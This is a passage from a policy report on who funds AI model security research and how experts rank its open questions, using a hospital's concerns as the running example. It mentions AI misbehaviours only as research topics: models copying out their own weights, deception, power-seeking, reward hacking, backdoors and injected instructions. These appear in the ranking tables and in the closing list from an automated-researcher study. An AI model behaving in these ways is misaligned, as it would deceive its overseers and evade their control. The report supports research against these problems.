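Two other parts of the US system offer researchers less than their size suggests. NIST also runs a consortium of about 280 organisations, one of whose six groups works on testing and evaluation. But FedScoop found no public record of the consortium's meetings or achievements, as it reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NSF, the main source of money for open university research, lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. In the same article, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing, but she hopes to give researchers access to the next level down.

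### United Kingdom

Britain spends more than the US on this kind of institution and has several funds that outside researchers can apply to. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund at the AI Security Institute for work on protecting critical systems and preventing misuse. Grants go up to £200,000, so the fund can pay for at least 25 projects. Brian Sims reported in a security magazine that the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which involves universities and the intelligence agencies, started with £8.22 million and invited industry to add more.

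The Alignment Project is bigger, at over £27 million according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It supports about 60 projects, with an average of about £450,000 each. Alignment research overlaps with security in the search for hidden goals, because a method for finding one that arose by accident might also find one that an attacker planted. Most alignment research has no attacker in its threat model, though, so not all of the £27 million should count as spending on model security.

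In October 2026 the government announced a much larger package of around £600 million. The table takes the amounts from CNA and the breakdown of the cyber defence money from Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

| Budget line | £ million | Could it fund research on securing models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Partly |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | No |
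| Biological surveillance and countermeasures | 65 | No |
| Centre for finding vulnerabilities in infrastructure | 70 | No, it uses AI to examine other systems |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | No, it uses AI agents as defenders |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 | Unclear |
| Investment in robotics and manufacturing firms | 60 | No |
| Regional projects, economics, chip design and a prize | 86 | No |

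About one-fifth of a package that news reports describe as protection against AI threats could go to the security of models, though the real share is probably much lower. The AI Security Institute spends part of its money testing whether models could help someone make a weapon or hack a network. These tests are important, but they don't examine what an attacker could do to the model itself.

The £120 million is still a large increase for the institute. If CAISSI's $10 million is one-eighth of the institute's annual budget, that budget is about $80 million, or £60 million, and the new money equals about two years of it. CNA and Eastern Eye don't report how many years the new money covers.

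### Europe, Canada, Japan and international efforts

The European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July 2026. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the Commission observes that most outside evaluation of advanced models takes place beyond the EU, and that European organisations depend on each provider's process for access. The plan includes an EU capacity to evaluate models and a "blueprint" for access, with contingency measures in case a provider withdraws access. It also promises a first research topic, SecureAI, on model security in the narrow sense of robustness against adversarial attacks. It isn't yet clear whether the plan will fund independent researchers or mainly pay for regulators' tests and products ready for use.

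National governments have mostly built institutes to do their own testing. Germany approved one in June 2026 and Japan has expanded the role of its existing one, but neither pays for outside research. France's institute has put the security of AI systems on its roadmap but has not specified how it would award grants. Italy earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, which reaches companies through venture capital.

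Canada is the main exception. Its research council and its signals intelligence agency jointly fund publishable work on "robust, secure and safe" AI, through multi-year projects costing several million dollars each. A Canadian researcher with an idea for a backdoor test would therefore have an obvious place to apply for funding, while a Japanese researcher might have to find a foreign funder.

International efforts have set research priorities but have not funded them. The Singapore Consensus calls for harder tests of cyber capabilities, tools that favour defenders, and shared reporting of serious incidents. The Paris Peace Forum wants funders and researchers to agree on a roadmap together, so that those who pay for the research also help set its priorities. This is a good idea, but the forum is mostly concerned with criminals and states that use AI to attack computers, rather than with the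 security of opaque systems used in settings such as hospitals. It was due to present its first results in November 2026.

### How much money there is

The best recent estimate of total spending comes from the same white paper, in which the Paris Peace Forum says philanthropists give about $200 million a year to AI safety and security research, or $1 for every $400 the world invests in advancing AI.

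The forum's 1:400 ratio doesn't follow from the figures behind it. A note puts annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $100 billion is 500 times the $200 million in safety funding, and $400 billion would be 2,000 times. The imbalance is real and may be larger than the forum says, but the ratio is too imprecise to quote as a measurement. It also compares all investment in AI with only one source of safety funding, and leaves out what governments and developers spend on safety and security.

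Adding the British and American institutes would bring the total to about $290 million a year. That sum still excludes AI Forge, ARIA's programme, NSF's grants and everything from Canada and the EU. It also includes much work unrelated to the hospital's questions, such as tests for biological risks and research on misaligned goals. Nobody seems to publish spending on model security in the narrow sense. Funders could work it out fairly easily if they recorded a threat model for each grant.

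Philanthropic funding depends on a few donors, most of them in the US and Britain. The largest is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. By 2023 it had given about $330 million to reduce risks from AI, and in 2025 it expected to award around $40 million in one call for technical safety research. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million to AI risks in 2025, but this includes money other donors gave on its advice, so adding up the donors' totals could count some money twice. Schmidt Sciences has an agenda on trustworthy AI that is closer to the hospital's concerns, and it also runs a five-year, $125 million programme with a much broader mandate.

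In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation pledged $100 million over five years for technology and security. Its first priority is to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, which mostly means defending ordinary systems rather than machine learning ones.

The field is fragile because it has so few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months. Researchers suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to replace it.

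The biggest unknown is how much developers spend on securing their own models. CNA reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. If it spent 1% of that on security research, that would be more than $120 million, over half of the entire philanthropic estimate. Developers might be by far the largest funders of this research, or they might spend most of their security budgets on guarding data centres. Published figures don't show which is true, so it is hard for anyone else to judge which work is neglected.

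### Grants, contracts, prizes and credits

A grant pays for proposed research whether or not it succeeds, which suits questions nobody can yet answer, such as whether a fully undetectable backdoor could survive ordinary training. The weakness is in how proposals are chosen. The Paris Peace Forum cites a study in which two reviewers of the same application agreed on little beyond the overall verdict, and another in which proposals that spanned more disciplines won funding less often. The backdoor test would need experts in machine learning, security and medicine, and each reviewer could find the parts outside their own field unconvincing. The Volkswagen Foundation has tried drawing lots among applications that pass a quality threshold, which at least spares reviewers from ranking applications they can't tell apart.

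Grants are also slow. One American philanthropist told the forum that five months from call to payment was probably the best case. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it could double before a team that applied for money to test defences against such AI received its first payment.

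A contract pays for a result that the funder specifies, and the funder can stop paying if the team falls behind. DARPA normally contracts directly with research teams. Contracts work well for a test facility or a verified piece of software, since both sides can tell whether it has been delivered. They would be a poor way to get a method for removing every backdoor from a large language model, because nobody can yet specify the intermediate steps.

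A prize pays only after somebody has met a stated goal, so it needs a reliable judge. Backdoor detection works well as a contest because the organisers plant the backdoors and know the answers. A prize for proving that a commercial model is clean would fail because no judge could check the winning entry. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to work unpaid. Two recent prizes have other purposes. Britain's £15 million prize is for using AI on public policy problems, starting with healthcare, and the EU's planned Grand Challenge is for using AI to repair vulnerabilities.

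Venture capital investors, including those in Italy, expect a return. They might fund a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals, but a free public test that every hospital could use would be a bad investment, however much good it did.

Companies increasingly give computing credits instead of cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and tools for a US programme that applies AI to science. The White House didn't say what period the pledges cover or how their value was calculated. A credit valued at list price probably costs the company much less than its face value, so these sums aren't comparable with grants.

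The kind of credit matters a great deal for security research. Computing credits let a researcher rent processors and train hundreds of clean and backdoored models. Model credits only let her query the donor's model, so she can't use them for weight analysis, probes or other work that needs the model's internals. Neither kind pays a salary. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity lab both kinds of credit, along with access to their models and technical help, according to a government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

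AI Forge is meant to provide money, computing and models together. This is probably the best of these arrangements for a project on large models, provided the companies let researchers examine the models as well as query them.

### Where agendas overlap and what they miss

The busiest area is testing what the newest models can do in cyberattacks. Britain's institute and CAISSI both do this. A US executive order of June 2026 added a classified process at the National Security Agency, and Germany, Japan, France and the EU are building or expanding their own capacity. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. But the teams differ in their benchmarks, access and computing power. Measured ability rises with the computing power used in a test, so two institutes may disagree about a model only because one had a smaller budget.

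Buyers such as hospitals get much less attention. Most of these programmes serve governments, armed forces or developers, all of which can negotiate better access than a hospital can. DARPA's first list included a challenge on finding the causes of failures without seeing inside the model. But that challenge was about diagnosing a long chain of actions after the event, and a hospital needs to know how a model might fail before it signs the contract.

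Maintenance is another gap. Somebody has to replace a test's problems, store models, check entries and help users for perhaps a decade. AI Forge's projects last a year at most, and the Challenge Fund's £200,000 would pay a very small team. No current programme is obviously responsible for maintaining such a facility after the researchers who built it have moved on.

Reviewers consider some work too applied for a research grant and too immature for an operational budget, researchers told the Paris Peace Forum. A trial of planted errors in a hospital, for example, would teach a computer scientist little that was new, and a health service would see it as an experiment on software it hasn't bought. An official at an international organisation also told the forum that benchmarks are mostly in English and so understate risks elsewhere. A hospital in Marseille would want to know whether a hidden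 instruction in French gets past a filter that developers tested in English.

### When developers pay for the research or help to choose it

Eight leading AI companies helped draw up the first AI Forge list, and companies will sit on the forum that chooses the projects. DARPA tells them that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems, and they have a stake in what that infrastructure measures.

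This can distort the research even if nobody suppresses a result. A company might sincerely prefer a project on containing agents, which it needs, to one on a cheap public test that could rank its model below a competitor's. Over several rounds, such preferences could leave the hospital's questions with the lowest priority. The first list included a challenge on credible benchmarks for certification, and the companies accepted it, which is some evidence against this worry. The challenge no longer has its own heading in the second list, but DARPA cut six challenges and may have merged it with another. It is too early in the programme to judge how the forum will choose.

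OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total, and the institute that runs the fund also evaluates leading developers' models. The institute could afford to lose this money, which is small compared with the government's £120 million. There are also personal connections between government and developers. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford praising the new lab. Clifford was the prime minister's adviser on AI until 2025 and now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Such a move is not improper, but in a field this small the same people will often advise governments and work for developers, so funders need clear rules about conflicts of interest.

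Developers influence research more through access to their models than through funding. Industry produced 87 of the notable AI models released in 2025, and universities produced one. Independent researchers can study the most capable models only on terms set by the developers, who can withdraw access, so researchers who expect to need it again have a reason to criticise developers less. Some governments have started to require developers to grant access, but mainly to regulators and the evaluators they appoint.

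Refusing all help from developers would make the research less useful. A university team on its own could study mostly open models, and methods that work on those may fail on the much larger models that vendors sell. Developers also know about attacks they haven't made public.

Public and charitable funding has its own risks. CAISSI's move towards the White House could affect which findings it releases. Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the field's work since 2016. Its choices may have been good, but few others could have funded research on any question it overlooked.

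Funders can reduce these risks by separating the people who give money from those who choose projects. Companies could contribute to a common fund and explain their problems to its reviewers without having a vote. Grants could guarantee the right to publish without a donor's approval, apart from a short delay to fix dangerous flaws. Access agreements should protect publication too. A developer could promise to keep a team's access open for a year after publication, whatever the team found. This would be a small commitment for the developer, and researchers could report that the model failed without losing access during that year.

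## How experts rank the open questions

Whoever chooses the projects will have to compare very different kinds of work, such as a test for backdoors, a verified interpreter and a better measure of robustness. No funder can pay for all of them, wait ten years and see which helped most. Most research agendas don't include this comparison. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, lists what researchers, developers and officials broadly agreed on after several rounds of comments. Such agreement is some evidence that a topic deserves money, but a funder with $10 million can't use it to decide which topics to leave out.

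Two studies asked experts to score the options. In May 2025, IAPS published a ranking based on a survey of researchers, and Gekker and colleagues published another in July 2026. The rankings appear to conflict on formal verification, which comes 54th in one and tenth in the other. Much of that gap comes from how the studies worded the options and used the scores.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

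Funders often compare problems on three properties. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much progress extra money would buy, and neglectedness is how little others are already doing. With suitable units, the three multiply to give what a funder wants to know:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in funding) × (percentage increase in funding ÷ extra dollar).

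The last term is neglectedness. An extra $1 million doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 1% to the funding of a field that has $100 million. Neglect alone doesn't make a problem a priority, since researchers may have avoided it because they think it's hopeless, in which case its tractability should be low.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI security, so both studies rely on scores from 1 to 5.

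### The IAPS survey

IAPS divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, grouped into 20 categories. It took most of them from a 2024 review of problems with language models and revised the list with about 15 experts. It then invited 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of papers it had picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied. Each chose the categories closest to their own expertise and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

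- Importance: solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's score, which IAPS calls its promise, is

promise = mean importance × mean tractability,

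with a maximum of 25. Neglectedness has no score of its own. The tractability question captures some of it, because $10 million should go further where others have spent little, but only if the respondent knew roughly what they had spent.

These were the top five:

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
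| 2 | Testing for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for ability in cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds ranked lowest. IAPS found that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. It calls this a strong signal for funders, but respondents were mostly rating their own fields and could be expected to find something in them worth funding.

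### How far to trust the order

The survey collected 546 assessments, only about five per area. Six of the top ten areas, including four of the top five, had three or four raters for each question. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have ranked third. With a 3, it would have ranked sixth.

The same is true lower down the list. Defending against poisoning and backdoors ranked 36th, with an average of 3.75 from four raters on both questions. If one rater had scored it a point higher on each question, it would have tied for 19th. For a funder who cut the list off at 20, that one person's scores would decide whether the topic was included.

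A few results have better support. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, which came sixth, and at least 14 rated evaluation methods and metrics, which came 14th. Both are among the five areas where IAPS found the most agreement. The agreement is greater than high scores alone would produce. Raters who average close to 5 can't be far apart, but evaluation methods averaged 4.14 for importance, which allows a variance of about 2.7, and the actual variance was 0.44.

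The design of AI systems that are easy to verify, which includes the guaranteed safe AI proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues, is at the other extreme. Its 12 raters gave it an average importance of 3.92 with a variance of 2.63, so some must have rated it near the top of the scale and others near the bottom. Its rank of 45th is a poor summary of these ratings, because some specialists consider the area essential and others consider it nearly useless.

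Another weakness, which more raters would not fix, is that different people rated different areas. If specialists in agents rate generously and specialists in proofs rate harshly, agents will rank higher whatever their merits. Two heavily overlapping areas about backdoors give a hint of how much this could matter. The one under robustness came 36th and the one under cybersecurity came 52nd. The robustness area includes removing backdoors, while the cybersecurity area covers only detecting them, but 16 places is a large gap for such similar work.

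IAPS acknowledges most of this. It describes the results as directional and warns that respondents may have favoured their own research, which it couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. However, it says that all 15 areas on its headline list averaged at least 4 on both questions, when two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

### The RAND and Irregular agenda

Gekker and colleagues consulted fewer people and used a more elaborate method. They invited 30 senior experts to preliminary interviews and held five. These interviews helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects and, after the researchers merged duplicates, scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The study reports on 68 projects.

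Seven other experts scored how much effort each project would take, counting organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers searched for existing efforts on each project from roughly the past five years, leaving out student work and anything too small to make substantial progress. The formula combines all three:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

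The formula accounts for neglectedness. If nobody is working on a project, it divides the project's importance by effort alone. If nine teams are, it divides by ten times as much, which assumes that a tenth team would contribute a tenth of the value. That assumption is reasonable for a shared glossary, which the field needs only once, but much less so for research on backdoors, where TrojAI got better results by combining detectors from different teams. The count of teams also treats a small laboratory and a large government programme as equal, and it omits secret work.

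Before averaging the importance scores, Gekker and colleagues rescaled them to match the wording of the guide that participants had used:

| Participant's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the formula | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

This has a dramatic effect. Suppose ten people all give a project a 4, so that its average is 10. If three of them change their minds and give it a 5, the average becomes

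(7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37.

On the original scale, the average would have moved only from 4.0 to 4.3. The scoring also gives enthusiasts far more weight than sceptics. If one of the ten raters had moved from 4 to 5, the average would have risen from 10 to 19, but if one had moved from 4 to 1, it would have fallen only to 8. In practice, a project's importance score is not much more than the percentage of raters who gave it a 5.

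The rescaling is sensible in principle, because the best research projects may be worth many times more than merely good ones, and the highest score the IAPS formula can give is less than five times the lowest. But a scale this steep needs a large panel, and this panel had at most 14 people. The rescaled scores for the project on formal verification, in tenth place, have a standard deviation of 42.56. Even if all 14 participants rated it, the standard error of its average would be about 11, which is roughly the gap between first place (46.89) and tenth (35.20), so it is better to treat the top ten as a group than as a ranked list.

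### Confidential computing and the resource hub

Dividing by effort changes the ranking completely, as two projects show. One, confidential computing, uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data even while the model is running. The other, a resource hub, would be a public collection of guidance and training materials on AI security.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
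| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Participants rated confidential computing about five times as important as the hub, but the hub was roughly a hundred times as cost-effective and ranked first. Given these scores, effort × (existing efforts + 1) must be about 2,100 for confidential computing and about 4 for the hub. The published tables don't list the effort scores and the counts of existing efforts separately, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from difficulty and how much from other people's work.

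The hub's first place also depends on a single rating. Twelve people rated it, and only one set of scores fits its published average and standard deviation (27.82). In that set, exactly one person gave it a 5. It averaged 2.75 on the original scale, below the midpoint. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

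The hub could still be worthwhile, since it would be cheap and a hospital's security staff might well use it. Irregular describes the cost-effective priorities as foundational and notes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. That is a fair reading, though a formula that divides by effort was likely to favour documents over research. A funder with $100,000 should probably start with the cost-effectiveness list, but one with $50 million could not spend it all on projects like the hub.

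### Commercial interests

Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments. Three of the researchers behind the agenda work there, including two founders who own shares, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith, another of the researchers, co-founded a company that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this and acknowledge that several of their recommendations could expand the market for both companies. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method could have favoured those interests.

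The projects closest to Irregular's business ranked high on cost-effectiveness, with protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems second and specifications for expert red-teaming third. This is weak evidence of bias, because the scores came from outside experts and someone with no stake could easily reach the same view. A hospital that can't examine its vendor's model, for example, has good reason to want better audits. But whoever lists and describes the options has some influence over the scores, so a repeat of the exercise by a group with no commercial interest in the results would be reassuring.

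The 53 respondents to the IAPS survey also had an interest in its results. A researcher who rates her own field highly may be helping to direct grants to it, and nobody asked the respondents to disclose their interests.

### Where the hospital's questions come

The IAPS list covers most of the questions that matter to the hospital, though many of the results rest on very few people:

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
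|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 52 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
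| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Adversarial robustness in vision systems | Not ranked | – | – | 2 or fewer |
| Auditing mechanisms | Not ranked | – | – | 2 or fewer |
| Privacy (five areas) | Not ranked | – | – | 2 or fewer |

Validating interpretability methods ranked 13th, with unusually strong agreement among the experts. Developing more methods ranked much lower. The analysis of features and circuits (groups of connected features) came 60th and was among the most disputed areas in the survey. These experts seem to want proof that the present tools work before anyone builds many more. This fits the results of the blind audits, where simple questioning often worked better than tools that read a model's internals.

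The two studies are closer on formal verification than their ranks suggest. IAPS asked about proofs that a model itself meets safety and performance requirements, including resistance to adversarial inputs. The workshop rated provable ways to stop specific dangerous actions, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers, and most of the work Gekker and colleagues suggested was on the infrastructure around agents, including verified limits on how much data can leave a network and provably complete activity logs. (They list this topic ninth, not tenth, because they merged two projects that ranked above it.) A funder could consistently consider proofs about large models a poor investment and still fund proofs about the software that confines them.

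The nearest match on the IAPS list is preventing a model from leaking or copying out its own weights, which came 58th with 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The workshop's version scored 35.20 for importance and only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Both groups therefore thought the problem important and hard. It looks like a priority in only one of the studies mainly because the importance list ignores difficulty. The problem may also have become easier since IAPS asked. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make verified software much cheaper to write, and the AI-written verifier that came second in the 2026 competition is some evidence for this.

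The low rank of robustness to perturbations is harder to interpret. The four experts who rated the area may have concluded from years of broken defences that $10 million would change little. They may also have doubted that altered inputs could kill 100 people, since they rated its importance low too.

### What the studies leave out

IAPS dropped 29 of its 105 areas because two or fewer people had answered one of the questions. This removed every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and systems other than language models, and with them three of the hospital's concerns: altered scans, auditing, and what outsiders could learn about its patients. The dropped areas have no score, so a reader who looks only at the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low priority.

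The definition of severe harm also disadvantages the hospital. A backdoor that killed one patient at each of 90 hospitals would fall below the threshold of 100 deaths, and almost any theft of medical records would fall far below it. IAPS had good reason to choose a number, because respondents would otherwise have interpreted "severe" differently. But this number favours research on weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, and those subjects fill much of the top ten.

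The limit of $10 million over two years puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. DARPA budgeted more than that for a single year of its explainable AI programme. IAPS recognises the problem and separately lists the areas that scored much higher on importance than on tractability. One of these is the detection of modified models and poisoned data, which ranked 52nd. That rank is therefore less relevant to a government that can spend $50 million over five years than to a small foundation.

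The workshop has gaps because it covered AI security in the broad sense. Gekker and colleagues publish scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, and none of the 20 is mainly about adversarial examples, backdoors or interpretability. The other 48 may include such projects, but their scores are unpublished, so readers cannot tell whether participants rated such work poorly or never considered it.

The workshop's participants came from AI, cybersecurity, policy and national security. Of the IAPS respondents who described themselves, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one had a government job. Neither study set out to recruit clinicians, safety engineers or people who buy these systems. The experts in both studies are much better placed to judge whether a method might work than whether a hospital could use it.

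The survey is also ageing. When its respondents answered, AI companies, nonprofits and the British and American institutes were already testing for dangerous abilities, but several other governments have since begun to build or expand their own testing. Spending another $10 million on this testing would probably achieve less now than it would have in early 2025.

### A better exercise

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide a useful model in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five defined levels of severity over the next five years, with and without extra precautions. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, so the 90 deaths in the hospital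 example would have counted as substantial.

Saeri and colleagues also published their data and the uncertainty in their results. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the top-ranked risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). For competition between developers or states, the average was 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%). These intervals overlap even with a panel this large, so rankings based on three or four people are probably less certain still. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and that slightly different definitions of severity could have moved some risks across their 10% reference line.

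Their study ranks risks, not research, so a funder would have to adapt it, mainly by asking about results that can be checked later. For example, the funder could ask, "If a team had $10 million and three years, how likely is it to build a test that finds 90% of planted backdoors in a commercial-sized model, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 clean models?" instead of "Would $10 million lead to significant progress on backdoors?" Asking the same question about $1 million and $100 million would show where small grants are wasted. After three years, the funder could compare the forecasts with what happened and give more weight to the experts who had forecast well.

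A shorter list of areas would help more than a larger survey. If raters' scores have a standard deviation of about 1, an area needs 25 raters to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.2. That would take 2,625 assessments for 105 areas, nearly five times what IAPS collected, but 500 for 20 areas, slightly fewer than it collected. All raters should also score a few of the same areas, so that the organisers can correct for harsh and generous raters. Each rater should state which areas they work in.

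To measure neglectedness, the organisers should count money instead of projects, but they can't do this until funders record how much they spend on each kind of attack. The organisers could then publish every individual score and a range of plausible ranks for each area, such as "between 5th and 20th".

Each member of a 60-person panel, including some hospital buyers and safety engineers, might need a day. At $1,000 each, their fees would total $60,000, or 0.6% of the $10 million that the ranking is meant to direct.

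## Arguments about which questions to fund first

Even a good survey scores each area by itself. It can't show that one project is useless until another is finished, or that a result needed in 2030 requires work to begin now. To put projects in order, a funder needs some principle, and there are at least five to choose from:

- Dependency: fund the work that other work needs.
- Lead time: start early on whatever takes longest.
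- Exposure: begin with uses where people already rely on opaque models.
- Incentives: leave to developers whatever they will pay for anyway.
- Durability: avoid work that will expire with the current generation of models.

They give different answers for measuring security, formal verification and detecting hidden behaviour.

### Dependency

The argument for funding measurement first is that nobody can recognise progress on the other questions without it. If a team claims to have a better backdoor detector, a funder needs a collection of clean and backdoored models to test it on. A researcher in Switzerland told the Paris Peace Forum that the field broadly knows what to study but lacks the "shared, governed substrate" that would make studies reproducible and comparable. Irregular likewise finds that the field has no common tools for assessment.

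The principle of funding measurement first assumes that other research needs the measurements and that measurement can advance without that research. The first assumption fits detection well but fits formal verification badly, because a program can check a proof without a benchmark once somebody has written the specification.

It is doubtful that measurement can be finished before other research is funded. Nobody can measure how hard a model is to fool without good attackers, and exact measurements of robustness on small networks require verification tools. TrojAI built its test models and its detectors in the same programme, and evaluators used each round of detectors to decide what to make harder in the next. Other research's dependence on tests is a good reason to fund them early, but not to fund them alone, because a funder who insisted on finishing them first might never fund anything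 else.

### Lead time

Some work takes years whatever the budget. A RAND report on protecting model weights argues that if AI improves rapidly, adequate security will require investment "starting today". IAPS identified eight areas that its respondents thought very important but not achievable with $10 million in two years. The eight, which do not include formal verification, are all either security engineering, such as confidential computing and protecting the supply chain, or attempts to understand models deeply. IAPS recommends programmes of two to five years for the security engineering.

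Each of the three candidates has a slow part. Formal verification requires writing specifications with doctors and engineers. Measurement depends on a register that compares test results with later attacks, which will be nearly empty for its first few years. Detection requires negotiating access to commercial models.

Starting a slow project early helps only if people know what the steps are. A specification for drug dosing takes a long time because many people have to agree on it, so starting in 2026 brings the finish forward. But nobody has a workable idea for a proof about a whole language model, and ten years of funding might produce nothing. Slow projects also require predicting what will be needed when they finish. A tamper-resistant chip designed around today's models could be unsuitable for the models in use by the time a factory can make it.

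### Exposure

It seems natural to fund research first on systems whose failures could already hurt people. This assumes that the research can reach the users of those systems in time, and that present uses are a fair guide to future harm.

Funding research according to exposure may favour different models from the ones most researchers study. The New Lines Institute, drawing on the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, reported in March 2026 that large language models were still largely absent from safety-critical uses. A funder who followed exposure strictly would measure the security of image classifiers before that of models that draft drug orders. The same funder would direct formal verification research at confining agents that companies already run, and detection research at checking models that buyers have already installed.

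Self-driving cars show why deployed systems deserve attention. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. The company's remote operators appear to have been overwhelmed. Nobody attacked the cars, but someone who learned to cause the same failure could stop many of them at once.

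A funder who always starts with current uses will always start late, because security is usually easier to build in before deployment than to add afterwards. The New Lines Institute cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings's point that drone technology had 30 years of sustained military research and development, while generative AI had none.

### Incentives

If a developer would have paid for a project anyway, a public grant mostly saves the developer money. By this argument, a funder should pay for public comparisons of security but not for a vendor's own red team. It should also pay for a dosing specification, because no single vendor would write one for its competitors, but perhaps not for software that confines commercial agents. Leading developers already search their own models for hidden behaviour, so the funder should support tests that outsiders can run.

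To fund only research that developers wouldn't do themselves, a funder has to know what they would do without the grant, and developers don't publish their security budgets. Also, if funders leave a subject to developers, nobody else checks the developers' results. It can therefore be worth paying to repeat work that a company has already done in private.

Funded research may also fail to reach users. Gekker and colleagues point out that distribution, integration and cost can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. For example, a vendor might have a strong incentive to invent a defence but no incentive to install it for a small hospital.

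### Durability

Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum that new models make their evaluation baselines outdated before they can finalise the results. Work that stays useful as models change avoids this problem. A dosing specification, for example, should outlast every model now on sale. A procedure for testing red teams with planted flaws should also last, though the flaws will need replacing. Detection work is the least durable because its probes and sparse autoencoders generally fit only one model.

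The New Lines Institute considers current machine learning too unreliable for safety-critical uses and wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion in funding over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. If this produced systems that engineers could verify, much of the research on securing opaque models would become unnecessary. But neuro-symbolic systems might never perform as well as opaque ones, and hospitals would keep using their current models in the meantime.

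Research can also be worth funding even if its results will go out of date. Flu vaccines need updating every year, but that isn't a reason to wait for one that lasts. Durability is most useful as a criterion for choosing between two versions of the same project, such as a fixed list of attacks and a team paid to keep inventing new ones.

### Anthropic's study of automated researchers

All five principles assume that research will go on costing roughly what it costs now. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give some reason to doubt it. In this study, published by Anthropic in August, AI agents searched for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models:

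- complying with jailbreaks
- following injected instructions
- revealing private information
- deception
- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- seeking power
- reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored
- hiding uncertainty

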